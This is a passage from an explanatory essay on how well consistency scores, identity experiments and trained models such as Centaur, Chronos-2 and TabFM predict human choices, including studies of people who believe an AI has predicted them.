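When 97 of these people returned about five months later, the reliability across the two occasions was 0.51. Nitsch and colleagues also reanalysed published data, comparing one half of each person's choices with the other half, and found reliabilities of 0.50 for the Dutch participants and 0.41 for Ahn's. Scores based on all the choices may be somewhat more reliable. In their own experiments, though, the five-month reliability was still low with 80 choices on each occasion.

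Letting people revise some of their choices didn't make the scores more reliable, which suggests that careless mistakes don't explain the unreliability. Nitsch and colleagues tentatively conclude that most people are consistent to a similar degree. That would make them hard to rank, just as bathroom scales accurate to half a kilo are good enough for most purposes but can't rank people whose weights differ by 200 grams. In these data, the average score predicted each person's later score about twice as well as their own earlier score did.

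The finding weakens comparisons between individuals more than it weakens the claim that people in general are far more consistent than random choosers. It doesn't refute the link with wealth, because noise in a measurement usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. But one person's score is a poor basis for judging how well a particular household manages its money. Aguiar and Kashaev cite the reliability problem as a reason for using GARP to generate training data for a forecasting model instead of to grade people.

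Economists also disagree about why people's choices are unstable. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again, and that researchers commonly offer six explanations, only one of which is random noise around a fixed utility function.

### Consistency, motive and prediction

Even from a perfectly reliable score, we would learn little about why someone chose as she did. The 25 students who always equalised payoffs may have cared about fairness, wanted to think of themselves as fair, or found equal shares the easiest rule to apply. Choi and colleagues concede that people may choose consistently in a complex task because they have adopted a simple rule, in which case their choices may not reveal their real preferences.

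A person with a low score can still be predictable. Suppose a shopper wants to impress her guests and always buys twice as many bags of the more expensive food as of the cheaper one. At Monday's and Tuesday's prices, her rule produces the same purchases that violated GARP in the earlier example, where the efficiency index was 0.8, well below the Dutch average. Yet anyone who knows her rule can predict her purchases exactly, at any prices and any income.

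The people in Ahn's experiment were less regular than that, but Aguiar and Kashaev's model forecast the choices of those who violated GARP almost as well as the choices of those who satisfied it. It scored 0.69 for the violators and 0.72 for the others, where 1 is a perfect forecast. Consistent choices can also be hard to predict, as with Aguiar and Kashaev's simulated consumers, who satisfied GARP perfectly but otherwise bought at random.

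## Experiments on identity, expression and defiance

Most experiments with budgets use points or tokens that mean nothing to the people who choose them. Other researchers have studied choices in which taking the money or the cheaper food also means, for example, thanking a disliked government or breaking a religious taboo. A forecaster can use their results if the same change in an offer affects people's choices the same way each time.

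### Thanking the United States for money

Bursztyn and colleagues divided their Pakistani participants equally among eight versions of the offer, which varied the funder, the bonus and whether the choice seemed private. These are the percentages who refused:

| Funder and bonus | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US government, 100 rupees | 25.2 | 17.0 |
| US government, 500 rupees | 9.7 | 14.8 |
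| Lahore university, 100 rupees | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Lahore university, 500 rupees | 5.6 | 9.7 |

Some men would refuse a bonus from anybody, and 8.4 per cent refused one from the university. Subtracting that from the 25.2 per cent who refused American money in private leaves 16.8 per cent who apparently turned down 100 rupees because the money was American.

When the American bonus was small, men refused it less often in public than in private, even though refusing in front of others makes a stronger statement. The drop of 8.2 percentage points could be chance (p = 0.10), but after subtracting the university's figures it grows to 10.9 points, with a p-value just under 0.05. Bursztyn and colleagues think some men hid their views to fit in. Men who refused in private knew that they were in a minority, guessing on average that 62 per cent of the others would accept. At 500 rupees, refusals were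 slightly more common in public, but the difference could easily be chance. The evidence for conformity therefore comes only from the smaller offer.

The effect of money also depended on whether people chose in private or in public. Raising the American bonus cut refusals by 15.5 points in private but by only 2.2 points in public. A forecaster who relied on the private result would have greatly overestimated the effect of a larger bonus in public.

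In 2015 the researchers offered 100 rupees of American money to 611 men at their homes around Lahore. The men answered on a tablet, and their total payment included a random amount, so the interviewer couldn't tell who had accepted. This time 34 per cent refused. A forecaster relying on the first experiment would have predicted about 25 per cent and been wrong by nine points, compared with 34 points for one who assumed that everybody takes free money.

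Individual men were harder to forecast. A forecast that every man near Lahore would accept would have been right about two-thirds of the time. Asking about their opinions might improve on this, because the men who had refused American money in the first experiment also reported worse opinions of the American government, but not of the Japanese government. However, they answered those questions after the offer, so refusing may have influenced their answers. The researchers also tried to link refusals to membership of an anti-American party, but found too few party members to tell.

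All the participants were literate men aged 18 to 35. Each received only one offer, so the experiments can't show whether a man who refuses once would refuse every time, like the woman with the weekly letter.

### What Indian households eat

People also express their identity through food, and they buy it often enough to leave a long record. In *How Do We Choose Our Identity?*, Atkin, Colson-Sihra and Shayo (2019) used 350,000 surveys of Indian households from 1987 to 2000. They assumed that each household belongs to a religious group and an ethnic group, and identifies with whichever gives it more utility. Identifying with a group means wanting to eat as its members typically do. It becomes more attractive when the group's diet gets cheaper, when the group gains status, or when something draws attention to membership.

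Suppose a family's religious diet costs 5 rupees a week more than its ethnic diet, and the family values identifying with its religion 3 rupees a week more than identifying with its ethnic group. It will eat the ethnic diet. If religious violence raises the 3 rupees to 7, the family will switch to the religious diet, and it will switch back when it forgets the violence.

After violence between Hindus and Muslims, Hindus avoided beef more strictly and Muslims avoided pork more strictly, as one would expect. Muslims also ate more beef and Hindus ate more pork, which this model predicts but a simpler account would miss. Ethnic groups include people of both religions, so the typical ethnic diet contains little of either meat. A Hindu family that moves towards its religious diet therefore eats less beef and stops observing the Muslim taboo on pork. The effect of an outbreak faded after about nine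 months.

The reverse happened when regions campaigned to become separate states along ethnic lines. As separation approached, diets on either side of a future border diverged, with one side eating more rice and the other more wheat. Families also kept religious taboos less strictly.

If pork becomes more expensive, a Muslim family that eats it has more reason to follow its religious diet. Since that diet also excludes alcohol, the family should drink less too. In the surveys, consumption of goods forbidden by the same religion did tend to rise and fall together. Status also had a small effect. When earnings rose by 20 per cent in the occupations typical of a religious group, its members became 0.72 percentage points more likely to abstain from a forbidden food.

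In the 2019 version, shifts in identity over the whole period lowered families' average calorie intake by an estimated 0.77 per cent. Among religious groups within districts, the estimated change ranged from a loss of 3.2 per cent at the 5th percentile to a gain of 2.2 per cent at the 95th. These are averages, and the changes may have been larger in the minority of families that switched identity. The averages are also fragile, because the 2019 version found a small net movement from religious to ethnic identities, while Atkin and colleagues' 2020 revision found a small net movement in the opposite direction.

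*The Caloric Costs of Culture* (Atkin, 2013) gives more direct evidence that people sacrifice nutrition for familiar food. It found that people who had moved between Indian states got fewer calories per rupee spent on food than neighbours who hadn't moved. A predictor that assumed everyone buys the cheapest adequate diet would be wrong about the migrants, but knowing where they came from would help predict what they buy.

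None of this was an experiment, and something else that affects diets might have changed at the same time as conflict or prices. The reasoning may also be circular, because Atkin and colleagues infer a family's identity from the food that identity is meant to explain. They partly answered this in the 2020 revision by comparing their estimates with elections. Places where diets had moved towards religion or ethnicity tended to show corresponding changes in votes for religious and ethnic parties. The version published in 2021 kept the main conclusions, that identity responds to status, attention and cost. They did not use the model to forecast the purchases of households it hadn't been fitted to, so how accurately it predicts remains unknown.

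### When payment hardens opposition

In both Pakistan and India, people were less likely to act on their identity when doing so cost them more money. But offering people money can make them less willing to compromise on what psychologists call "sacred values", which are things people say they would not trade for any material benefit.

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues studied such values in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007). They surveyed about 600 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. The disputed issues included land, Jerusalem and the right of refugees to return. The researchers first identified the people who thought that no benefit could ever justify giving up their side's claim. They then compared reactions to three kinds of hypothetical peace deal:

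- The participant's side would give up part of what it claimed, in return for peace.
- It would make the same concession and also receive a material benefit, such as money.
- It would make the same concession, and the other side would give up something that it held sacred itself.

People who held the issue sacred felt more anger or disgust at the deal with the added benefit than at the basic deal, and showed more support for violent opposition to it. They were less hostile when the other side made a sacrifice of its own. People who did not hold the issue sacred did not react this way to the added benefit.

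A model that only adds money to utility can't produce this result. If *L* is the loss from giving up the claim and *m* is the value of the payment, accepting is worth

−*L* + *m*

which rises with *m*. Making *L* enormous doesn't help. It explains why people reject both deals, but still implies that the paid deal is slightly less bad. Giving the sacred value absolute priority over money fails for the same reason, because a payment could then break a tie but could never make a deal worse.

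The model needs a term for what the payment does to the meaning of the deal. Accepting land for peace may be a painful compromise, while accepting money for it is a sale. Let *K* be the extra loss from selling, which applies only if there is a payment, and let *R* be the value of a sacrifice by the other side. Accepting is now worth

−*L* + *m* − *K* + *R*

Suppose *L* is 100, the payment is worth 20, *K* is 50 and a sacrifice by the other side is worth 30. The basic deal is then worth −100, the paid deal −130 and the deal with a matching sacrifice −70. People with sacred values ranked the deals in the same order, with the matching sacrifice first, the basic deal second and the paid deal last. For everyone else, *K* is close to zero, so payment improves the deal.

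This is still a utility function, and it resembles Bénabou and Tirole's model of blood donation, in which a payment changes what an act signals about the person. The difference between *L* and *K* matters a great deal to a predictor deciding what to offer, because one that had learned only that the other side was reluctant would keep raising the payment without understanding why talks were getting worse.

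The researchers asked people whether the issue was negotiable, which gave them evidence for *K* besides the reactions it is meant to explain. The answers predicted the direction in which a payment would change people's reactions. *K* is not necessarily large when identity is involved, since in private the Pakistani men refused American money less often when the sum was larger.

The study's main limit is that it measured what people felt and said about imaginary deals, which they could not actually accept or reject. An angry survey answer has much smaller consequences than rejecting a real treaty. A large enough payment would outweigh *K* if *K* is a fixed amount, but no payment would be enough if *K* grows faster than the payment. A forecaster would have to test offers of several sizes to find out which is true.

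### Votes that are unlikely to decide anything

People give up little by expressing themselves when they answer hypothetical questions. The same is true when they vote in a large election, as Hamlin and Jennings point out, because a single vote almost never decides the result.

Economists can test whether the satisfaction of voting for something affects how people vote by varying, in a laboratory, the probability *p* that a person's vote decides the result. Suppose a proposal would take 10 dollars from a woman and give it to charity. She gets satisfaction worth 50 cents from voting for it, and doesn't otherwise care what happens to the charity. Voting for it loses her 10*p* dollars on average, so she will do so when *p* is below 5 per cent. At any *p* above zero, a person who cares only about the money will vote against the proposal, and one who cares enough about the charity will vote for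 it. Only people with a motive like hers should switch as *p* changes.

The results are mixed. Moses Shayo, one of the researchers in the Indian study, and Alon Harel varied the probability that a vote would affect the outcome in *Non-Consequentialist Voting* (2012), while keeping the rest of the decision the same. The change had a significant effect, and they concluded that at least 12.5 per cent of their participants cared about how they voted, apart from any effect on the outcome. Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni also found supporting evidence in *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (2009). In their experiment, people were more willing to vote for what they thought ethical, against their own financial interest, when their votes were less likely to matter.

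Two other experiments found no such effect. In Jean-Robert Tyran's *Voting When Money and Morals Conflict* (2004), participants voted on giving money to charity. Their support did not depend on the chance of being decisive in the way the theory predicts, but they were more likely to approve a donation if they expected others to approve it. Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad studied votes on redistributing money in *Voters, Dictators, and Peons* (2014). If expressive motives take over when a vote hardly matters, financial interests should have less influence on those votes. They had about as much influence whether or not a vote was likely to count. Bursztyn and colleagues call this second experiment a sharp test of expressive motives, but note that it used students in a laboratory and asked about their views directly.

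These findings could all be true if only a minority of people switch and some experiments were too small, or too different in design, to detect them. People may also vote out of habit as though their vote were decisive, or fail to distinguish between small probabilities. Neither explanation would make votes hard to forecast. If one voter in eight switches, support will differ by about 12.5 points between the lowest and highest chances of being decisive, and a forecaster who ignores that chance will miss the difference. If nobody switches, the forecaster can ignore it and focus on what each voter stands to gain and expects others to do.

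### People who think an AI has predicted them

The Underground Man claimed that people would harm themselves to avoid being predictable. Nobody in the experiments described so far had been told that their behaviour was being predicted. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports a series of online studies, with 1,305 participants, in which people were told this.

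They adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A participant may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A contains 1 dollar. Box B contains 3 dollars if an AI has already predicted that she would take only box B, and otherwise it is empty. She doesn't know the prediction, and her choice can't change what is in the box, so taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking only box B.

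The argument for taking only box B is that a participant's choice is evidence of what the AI predicted. If she thinks the AI is right with probability *p*, she expects 3*p* dollars from box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − *p*) dollars from both boxes, so box B alone has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above two thirds. Participants were told nothing about the AI's accuracy, and there was no real prediction.

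In the first study, 41 per cent of 100 participants took only box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, and 26 per cent did when a random wheel filled the box. A second study with 601 people found a larger gap, with 45 per cent and 42 per cent in two AI conditions and 15.3 per cent in each of two random conditions. In one of the AI conditions, participants first answered eight personal questions from a chatbot, which researchers had instructed to end by claiming it knew what the participant would do next. This made no significant difference.

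Each person who took only box B gave up a dollar. Across the two studies, about 43 per cent of people in the AI conditions did this, so the average loss in those conditions was 43 cents. That is 42.9 per cent of what they could have earned if the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and 10.7 per cent if it always predicted that they would take only box B.

People who heard that they had been predicted were more likely to make a choice that cost them money, but many did so to match the prediction, whereas the Underground Man would have done so to defy it. They thought the AI had probably foreseen their choice, so they made the choice they hoped it had foreseen. A few did try to outwit it. One, who assumed that the AI would predict a cautious choice, wrote, "I tried to do the opposite that the AI could predict". If she was right about the AI, box B was empty and she got nothing.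 Naito and Shirado quote such answers only as examples, so the answers don't show how many participants were defiant. The choices don't show this either, because defiant and compliant participants both took only box B.

Another study by the same researchers came closer to testing defiance. In it, 201 people played five rounds and learned the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. The figures are the shares of people whose choices matched the prediction. The one-box figure for round five follows from the overall match rate of 59.2 per cent.

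| Study | Prediction | In line | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | One box | 41% | 59% |
| Repeated study, round five | One box | about 49% | about 51% |
| Repeated study, round five | Both boxes | 69.4% | 30.6% |

After a few rounds, people in the one-box group had good reason to think that the AI would predict one box again. Taking both would then have defied the prediction and earned an extra dollar, yet the share taking one box did not fall significantly. In the other group, defying the AI meant taking an empty box, and fewer people took only box B as the rounds went on. In the last round 30.6 per cent still did, which is a rough upper limit on defiance in that group. The true figure is probably lower, since about 15 per cent of people in the earlier study had taken only box B when a random device filled it, and others may have hoped that the AI would change its prediction.

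Over the five rounds, the overall match rate rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent although the AI never changed its predictions. If many people had wanted to prove the AI wrong, the rate should have fallen.

Group behaviour was regular enough to forecast. The first two studies took place about ten months apart, and the share of people who took one box when an AI was predicting them stayed between 41 and 45 per cent. Individuals were harder to forecast. In the second study, guessing "both boxes" for everyone would have been right 85 per cent of the time in the random conditions, but only about 56 per cent of the time in the AI conditions. Although most people weren't trying to be unpredictable, telling them about the prediction thus made them harder to predict.

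Naito and Shirado also fitted several models of how participants reasoned. The best one, which mixed the two arguments about the boxes, had an error score of 713, better than the 830 from guessing one half every time. But a forecaster who ignored how participants reasoned, and gave everyone in the AI conditions a 43.5 per cent chance of taking one box and everyone else 15.3 per cent, would have done better still, with a score of about 670 when calculated from the shares they report.

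Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy did little to predict their choices. On average they thought it was right about 62 or 63 per cent of the time, just under the two thirds needed to justify taking one box, and those who took one box held similar beliefs to those who took both. Beliefs about free will didn't predict the choice either. People who knew more about AI and people who liked risk were somewhat more likely to take one box, so a forecaster with more information about each person could probably improve on 56 per cent.

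The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In another study, 303 people read stories such as one in which a company offers a job only if it predicts that the applicant won't interview elsewhere. They made the choice equivalent to taking one box 36.6 per cent of the time when a human expert made the prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI did, and 10.6 per cent when nobody did. These choices were hypothetical, and the stakes in the other studies were only a few dollars.

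No participant saw the AI's prediction before choosing, so these studies don't test the Underground Man's claim in its strongest form. A direct test would make a forecast for each person, announce it to half of them and keep it sealed for the rest. If the sealed forecasts were right 80 per cent of the time and the announced ones 60 per cent, announcing them would have lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. It would also help to vary how much money people lose by defying the forecast, since those who would give up a dollar to defy it may not give up a month's wages.

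## How well trained models predict choices in experiments

In Naito and Shirado's experiments, the best model of how people reasoned about the boxes predicted better than blind guessing but worse than a forecast based only on group averages. A model's error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple forecast would have done and how much of the error was unavoidable.

### Between a baseline and a ceiling

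Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues combined these comparisons in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022). They define a model's completeness as

(E(baseline) − E(model)) / (E(baseline) − E(best))

where E(baseline) is the average error of a simple forecast, E(model) is the model's own error, and E(best) is the lowest error that any forecast could reach with the same information. A model with a completeness of 0 is no better than the baseline, and one with a completeness of 1 captures everything predictable.

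Suppose a diner orders fish on 80 per cent of her visits to a restaurant, and the waiter sees nothing that distinguishes one visit from another. If we score forecasts by their mean squared error, a baseline that always forecasts a 50 per cent chance of fish has an error of 0.25. The best possible forecast, 80 per cent, still has an error of 0.16 because the waiter can't tell on which visits she will order something else. A model that predicts 70 per cent has an error of 0.17. This is only about a third lower than the baseline's error, but the model achieves 0.08 of the possible 0.09 reduction, a completeness of 0.89, so little further improvement is possible.

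When many people answer the same questions, researchers can estimate E(best) by using the average answer to each question as the forecast. Fudenberg and colleagues found that prospect theory was about 95 per cent complete at predicting how much money people think a simple lottery is worth. Models of how people try to make up random sequences of coin tosses scored far lower.

Psychologists call the best attainable score the noise ceiling. It depends on what the forecaster knows, so someone with more information may be able to exceed it. If the waiter discovers that the diner orders meat whenever her brother comes, and only then, he can predict her order on every visit. The best possible error then falls to zero, and the completeness of the old model falls from 0.89 to 0.32.

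### From contests to large datasets

From 2010 the psychologist Ido Erev and colleagues ran contests in which teams predicted how people would choose between gambles in experiments whose results they hadn't seen. In the 2015 contest, models built from psychological theory beat general machine-learning programs. The winning entry in 2018 fed a psychological theory's predictions into a machine-learning program.

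In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published people's choices in about 13,000 gambling problems, enough to train a neural network, a program that learns a flexible formula from examples. The network captured patterns that none of the 21 existing theories they tested did. For example, the value people placed on a gamble depended partly on what the other gamble offered.

Tobias Thomas and colleagues reported in 2024 that some of this was peculiar to the dataset. Peterson's participants took part online, and their choices were closer to fifty-fifty than those of people in laboratories, even when one gamble was plainly better. When Thomas's team added this kind of noise to a network trained on laboratory choices, the network predicted the online choices better than any other model that hadn't been trained on them. Networks trained on Peterson's data had apparently learned this group's carelessness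 as well as how people value gambles, and people may be less careless when a choice matters more.

### Centaur

Peterson's network could predict only choices between gambles. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, which predicts behaviour in many kinds of experiment. They started with Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 experiments. The collection covers about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices. Each transcript describes in English what one participant read, saw, chose and earned, and Centaur learned to predict the choices.

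Centaur generally predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than models that psychologists had designed for the particular task. Binz's team then replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, offered three options where the training data had only two, and tried a test of logical reasoning unlike any in it. Centaur predicted people's responses in all three cases better than Llama without the extra training. In six further outside experiments, Centaur clearly beat Llama in five, but the difference in the sixth, a long planning task, could have been chance.

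Centaur had one advantage in the comparison with the specialised models, because it was given a participant's earlier choices and could adjust to her habits, whereas each specialised model used the same parameters for every participant.

Those earlier choices also let Centaur exceed the noise ceiling in the two experiments where the team estimated one. The usual estimate treats each choice as independent of the ones before it. When the team made Centaur predict each choice without seeing the others, it did about as well as the specialised models, reaching roughly half of the estimated ceiling.

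Critics doubted that Centaur understood the experiments. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which it had done best. One version deleted the instructions, and another replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When only the list of past choices remained, it still outperformed them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

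However, the changes did affect Centaur, as its forecasts were significantly worse with every altered version than with the original. The instruction to answer "J" is also an odd test of forecasting, because the participants never saw it and a model that followed it would have predicted them badly. It would be fairer to give people new instructions too, and check whether the forecasts change in the same way as their behaviour.

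Orr, Cranford and colleagues (*Not Even Wrong*, 2025) object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. A theory of memory rules some things out, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could have learned that pattern just as easily if the transcripts had contained it. It also has about 7,000 parameters for each choice in its training data. The objection is right about explanation, and it matters for prediction when conditions change, because a model that rules nothing out gives no reason to expect old patterns to continue.

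### Small models and missing information

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested whether such a model needs to be so large and what information it uses. They trained fourteen models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. They measured each model's error as the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice, so lower is better.

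After the extra training, model size made little difference to how well the models predicted new participants in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet's own copy of Centaur scored 0.524, which is what a model would score if it always gave the actual choice a probability of 59 per cent. A model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.731 before the extra training (equivalent to 48 per cent) and 0.528 afterwards. One with 14 billion parameters scored 0.509 afterwards (60 per cent). Each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before. These models may be close to the noise ceiling for the experiments in the collection, although Oh and Gobet concede that a different training method might improve the predictions further.

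They then removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments. In one of the original transcripts, for example, a participant sees "a small white triangle", presses R and learns that R was correct. Oh and Gobet replaced such details with phrases like "a shape", and in another version they removed everything but the past choices and a list of the available answers. They measured the information a model retained as

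(ln *k* − error with the altered transcript) / (ln *k* − error with the full transcript)

where *k* is the number of possible answers and ln *k* is the score for guessing at random. This has the same form as completeness, with random guessing as the baseline and the full transcript as the ceiling. The averages for eight models were:

| What the model could read | Information retained |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
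| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with vague phrases for what people saw and earned | −0.12 |
| Past choices and the available answers | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced accuracy only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found. But given only people's past choices, without what they saw or what resulted, the models did worse than random guessing. So their accuracy doesn't come only from people's tendency to repeat their choices. The negative figures probably understate how well past choices predict later ones, because the models had trained on full transcripts. A model trained on past choices alone might do better.

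In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the forecasts in an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects and each trial was independent of the others. Shuffling did change the forecasts in an experiment where people chose between smaller sums now and larger sums later, as it should, because each offer depended on the previous answer.

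The models did much worse on eighteen experiments from outside the collection. Eight of the models had scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments (lower is better), but they scored between 0.788 and 1.033 on the new ones, where larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen models beat the best model without any extra training. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the experiments differ in difficulty and in the number of options. But a model that predicts choices almost as well as possible in one kind of experiment may predict them poorly in another.

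### Training on imaginary maximisers

Aguiar and Kashaev trained Chronos-2 on simulated choices, rather than more human ones, to improve its forecasts of investors, most of whom violated GARP. Each simulated consumer made 50 random purchases of three goods, with a budget of 100 each time, and the program rejected any purchase that would have violated GARP. The program didn't assign the consumers utility functions, but by Afriat's theorem some increasing utility function fits each set of purchases that passes the check, so the method covers a wide variety of tastes. Aguiar and Kashaev simulated 50,000 consumers and used 40,000 of them for training.

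They measured error as the average distance between the quantities the model predicted and those a real person chose:

| Choices forecast | Random purchases | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 with extra training | Reduction from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| Next 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| Next 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| Next 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

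After the extra training, the model's error was about 14 in every row. The error fell most for the next choice because the original Chronos-2 predicted that choice unusually badly. That row also contains only one choice per person, 154 in all, so the other three rows are a better guide to the size of the gain.

The gain could have come from something simpler than consistency. Suppose someone spends 40 of her 100 on a good that costs 2 and buys 20 units. If the price rises to 4 and she still spends 40, she buys 10. A general forecasting model's predictions might not reflect that quantities must fall in this way when the budget is fixed, but the model could learn this from training on any simulated consumers with a budget. To isolate the effect of consistency, someone could train another copy of Chronos-2 on consumers simulated without the GARP check. Aguiar and Kashaev report no such comparison.

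Training improved the ten-choice forecasts for 121 of the 154 people and made them worse for 33. More consistent people were easier to predict, but the correlation between a person's efficiency index and forecast accuracy was only 0.46. Aguiar and Kashaev therefore advise using the trained model for everybody instead of selecting people by their efficiency index.

The model's error was a little less than half that of random purchases. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, but we can't calculate the model's completeness without an estimate of the noise ceiling.

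### One utility rule for many kinds of choice

Economists usually fit separate utility functions to choices about risk, delay and sharing. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) tried to use a single function for all of them. The data come from 1,000 American adults who each answered 26 questions in eight areas, including known risks, unknown risks, losses, waiting for money and dividing it with others.

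Each question was a list of choices. For example, each row might offer a choice between the same lottery ticket and a sum of money, with the sum rising from 1 dollar in the first row to 10 dollars in the last. A person takes the ticket in the early rows and the money in the later ones, so the row where she switches is enough to show all her choices.

Aguiar hid some of a person's answers and predicted them from the rest with TabFM, a Google model for tables of data. Aguiar gave TabFM 100 other people's answers to the hidden question as examples but kept its parameters fixed. The main test hid all of a person's answers in one area. For 100 people set aside in advance, TabFM's predictions were off by 3.5 rows on average, compared with 4.3 for predicting the typical answer for everyone. When Aguiar replaced each person's visible answers with a mixture of other people's, the average error rose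 to 4.5 rows. A person's choices in one area therefore help predict her choices in another, though the improvement is modest.

Hiding one answer at a time made the task much easier, because the model usually had the person's answers to similar questions. Its predictions were within two rows of the right answer 70 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for predicting the typical answer. The person's other choices were far more informative than personal details. Given only those choices, the model was within two rows 69 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when given only age, income, test scores and other personal details.

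Aguiar then replaced the last stage of TabFM with a utility function. Before making a forecast, TabFM turns the question, the person's other answers and the 100 examples into a list of 2,048 numbers. Aguiar compressed these to 128, multiplied each by a fixed weight and combined the results into a single number μ between 0 and 1. Let *s* be the share of rows on which an answer picks the first option, such as the lottery ticket. The utility of that answer is

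V(*s*) = −|*s* − μ|

The weights are the same for all people and all 26 questions. Suppose μ is 0.43 for a list with ten rows. Taking the ticket on four rows then has a utility of −0.03, compared with −0.07 for five rows and −0.57 for all ten, so the model predicts that the person will take it on four.

On a scale where a perfect forecast has an error of 0, this rule had an average error of 0.141, compared with 0.234 for the typical answer and 0.125 for TabFM's own forecasts. It therefore kept

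(0.234 − 0.141) / (0.234 − 0.125)

or 85 per cent of TabFM's improvement. When Aguiar chose the weights without using any answers from the area to be predicted, the rule still kept 78 per cent. It also reproduced which attitudes tend to go together, for instance whether people who avoid one kind of risk avoid another, although it made these links too strong.

The 85 per cent figure comes from the 800 people in the training group, not from the 100 people set aside. Aguiar predicted the answers of each half of the training group using weights fitted to the other half, so the model was not just memorising people's answers. But these forecasts are about as accurate as those in the easier test, where TabFM was given answers to similar questions.

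"One utility function" also means less here than in an economics textbook. In the formula, μ is in effect a forecast of the person's answer, and utility measures how close an answer is to that forecast. Maximising this utility therefore means giving the available answer nearest to the forecast. Everything specific to the person and the question, including whether it is about risk or fairness, is already in the 2,048 numbers. The function resembles the one that assigns 1 to whatever the woman does about the note and 0 to anything else, except that it gives intermediate values to answers close to the forecast.

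The result is still somewhat informative, because a set of weights that worked for risk could have failed for sharing, and this one didn't. But TabFM uses the same final stage for every question, so its 2,048 numbers probably encode its forecasts in much the same way each time. The 85 per cent may largely reflect how well a simple formula can approximate that final stage.

A utility function for money can predict a choice between two lotteries that nobody has faced before. Aguiar's rule, by contrast, needs 100 other people's answers to the same question, and he says extending it to new payoffs would require TabFM's numbers to keep the same meaning when the payoffs change. The rule also isn't yet a good source of probabilities. Its formula, taken literally, makes the best answer in the ten-row example only about 1.7 times as likely as the worst. Aguiar doesn't claim that these probabilities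 are accurate, but a maximiser would need accurate ones to decide what to do.

*Personalized Decision Modeling* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each person in words. Its system first uses a language model to find a utility formula for each demographic group, then writes a description of how each person decides and revises it by checking it against that person's choices. Zhao and colleagues tested it on predicting how people travel between Swiss cities and whether they get vaccinated. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was at least 6.5 per cent higher than that of the best rival. Removing either the formula or the description lowered performance by at least 18 per cent. Zhao and colleagues note that general language models tend to focus on cost and time and overlook personal preferences, such as a traveller's loyalty to her rail pass.

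### Do language models expect people to be rational?

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions from several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with a large collection of human decisions. The models predicted that people would choose the option with the highest average payoff more often than they really did. For instance, most people would turn down a coin toss that pays 110 dollars for heads and costs them 100 dollars for tails. A forecaster who assumed that people choose the highest average payoff would expect them to accept, because the toss is worth 5 dollars on average.

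People also overestimate how rational others are. When Liu and colleagues asked models to infer a person's preferences from her decisions, the models' inferences closely matched people's. The models may have learned from human writing how people expect others to behave, which isn't quite how they behave. If so, the assumption of rationality comes from the training text, and a predictor could make it without being a utility maximiser.

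Newer studies mostly measure models' own choices. In Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues' *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reasoned before answering followed the axioms of rational choice more closely than models that didn't and, without other instructions, chose the option with the highest average payoff. One small model showed little aversion to losses and hardly distorted probabilities, but it avoided unknown risks almost completely. When told to feel even mild fear, it stopped gambling altogether, a much stronger reaction than people have.

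Other results are more mixed. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated business experiments with language models as participants. When forecasting demand, the models overreacted to news in stable markets and underreacted in unstable ones, as people do. On average, though, their decisions were closer to optimal than people's.

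A model can also match people's choices while weighing price and quality differently. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked twelve models to choose between standard and premium versions of products. Every model picked the premium version more often when the purchase was a treat than when it was routine, as people tend to. The paper tests a theory that a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price, but only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and situation showed both changes. A forecaster using such a model might correctly predict that shoppers will buy expensive jam as a treat, but misjudge how many will stop buying it when the price rises.

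A program can choose like a maximiser and still predict that people won't, so these newer findings don't show what current models predict people will do. Liu and colleagues tested such predictions directly, but with models from 2024. Training a language model to be a helpful assistant may make it worse at imitating people, as the title of Binz, Akata and colleagues' *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) suggests. Oh and Gobet report that the finding holds across model families and sizes, and they trained their own models from versions that hadn't had this training.

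### Few costly choices about identity
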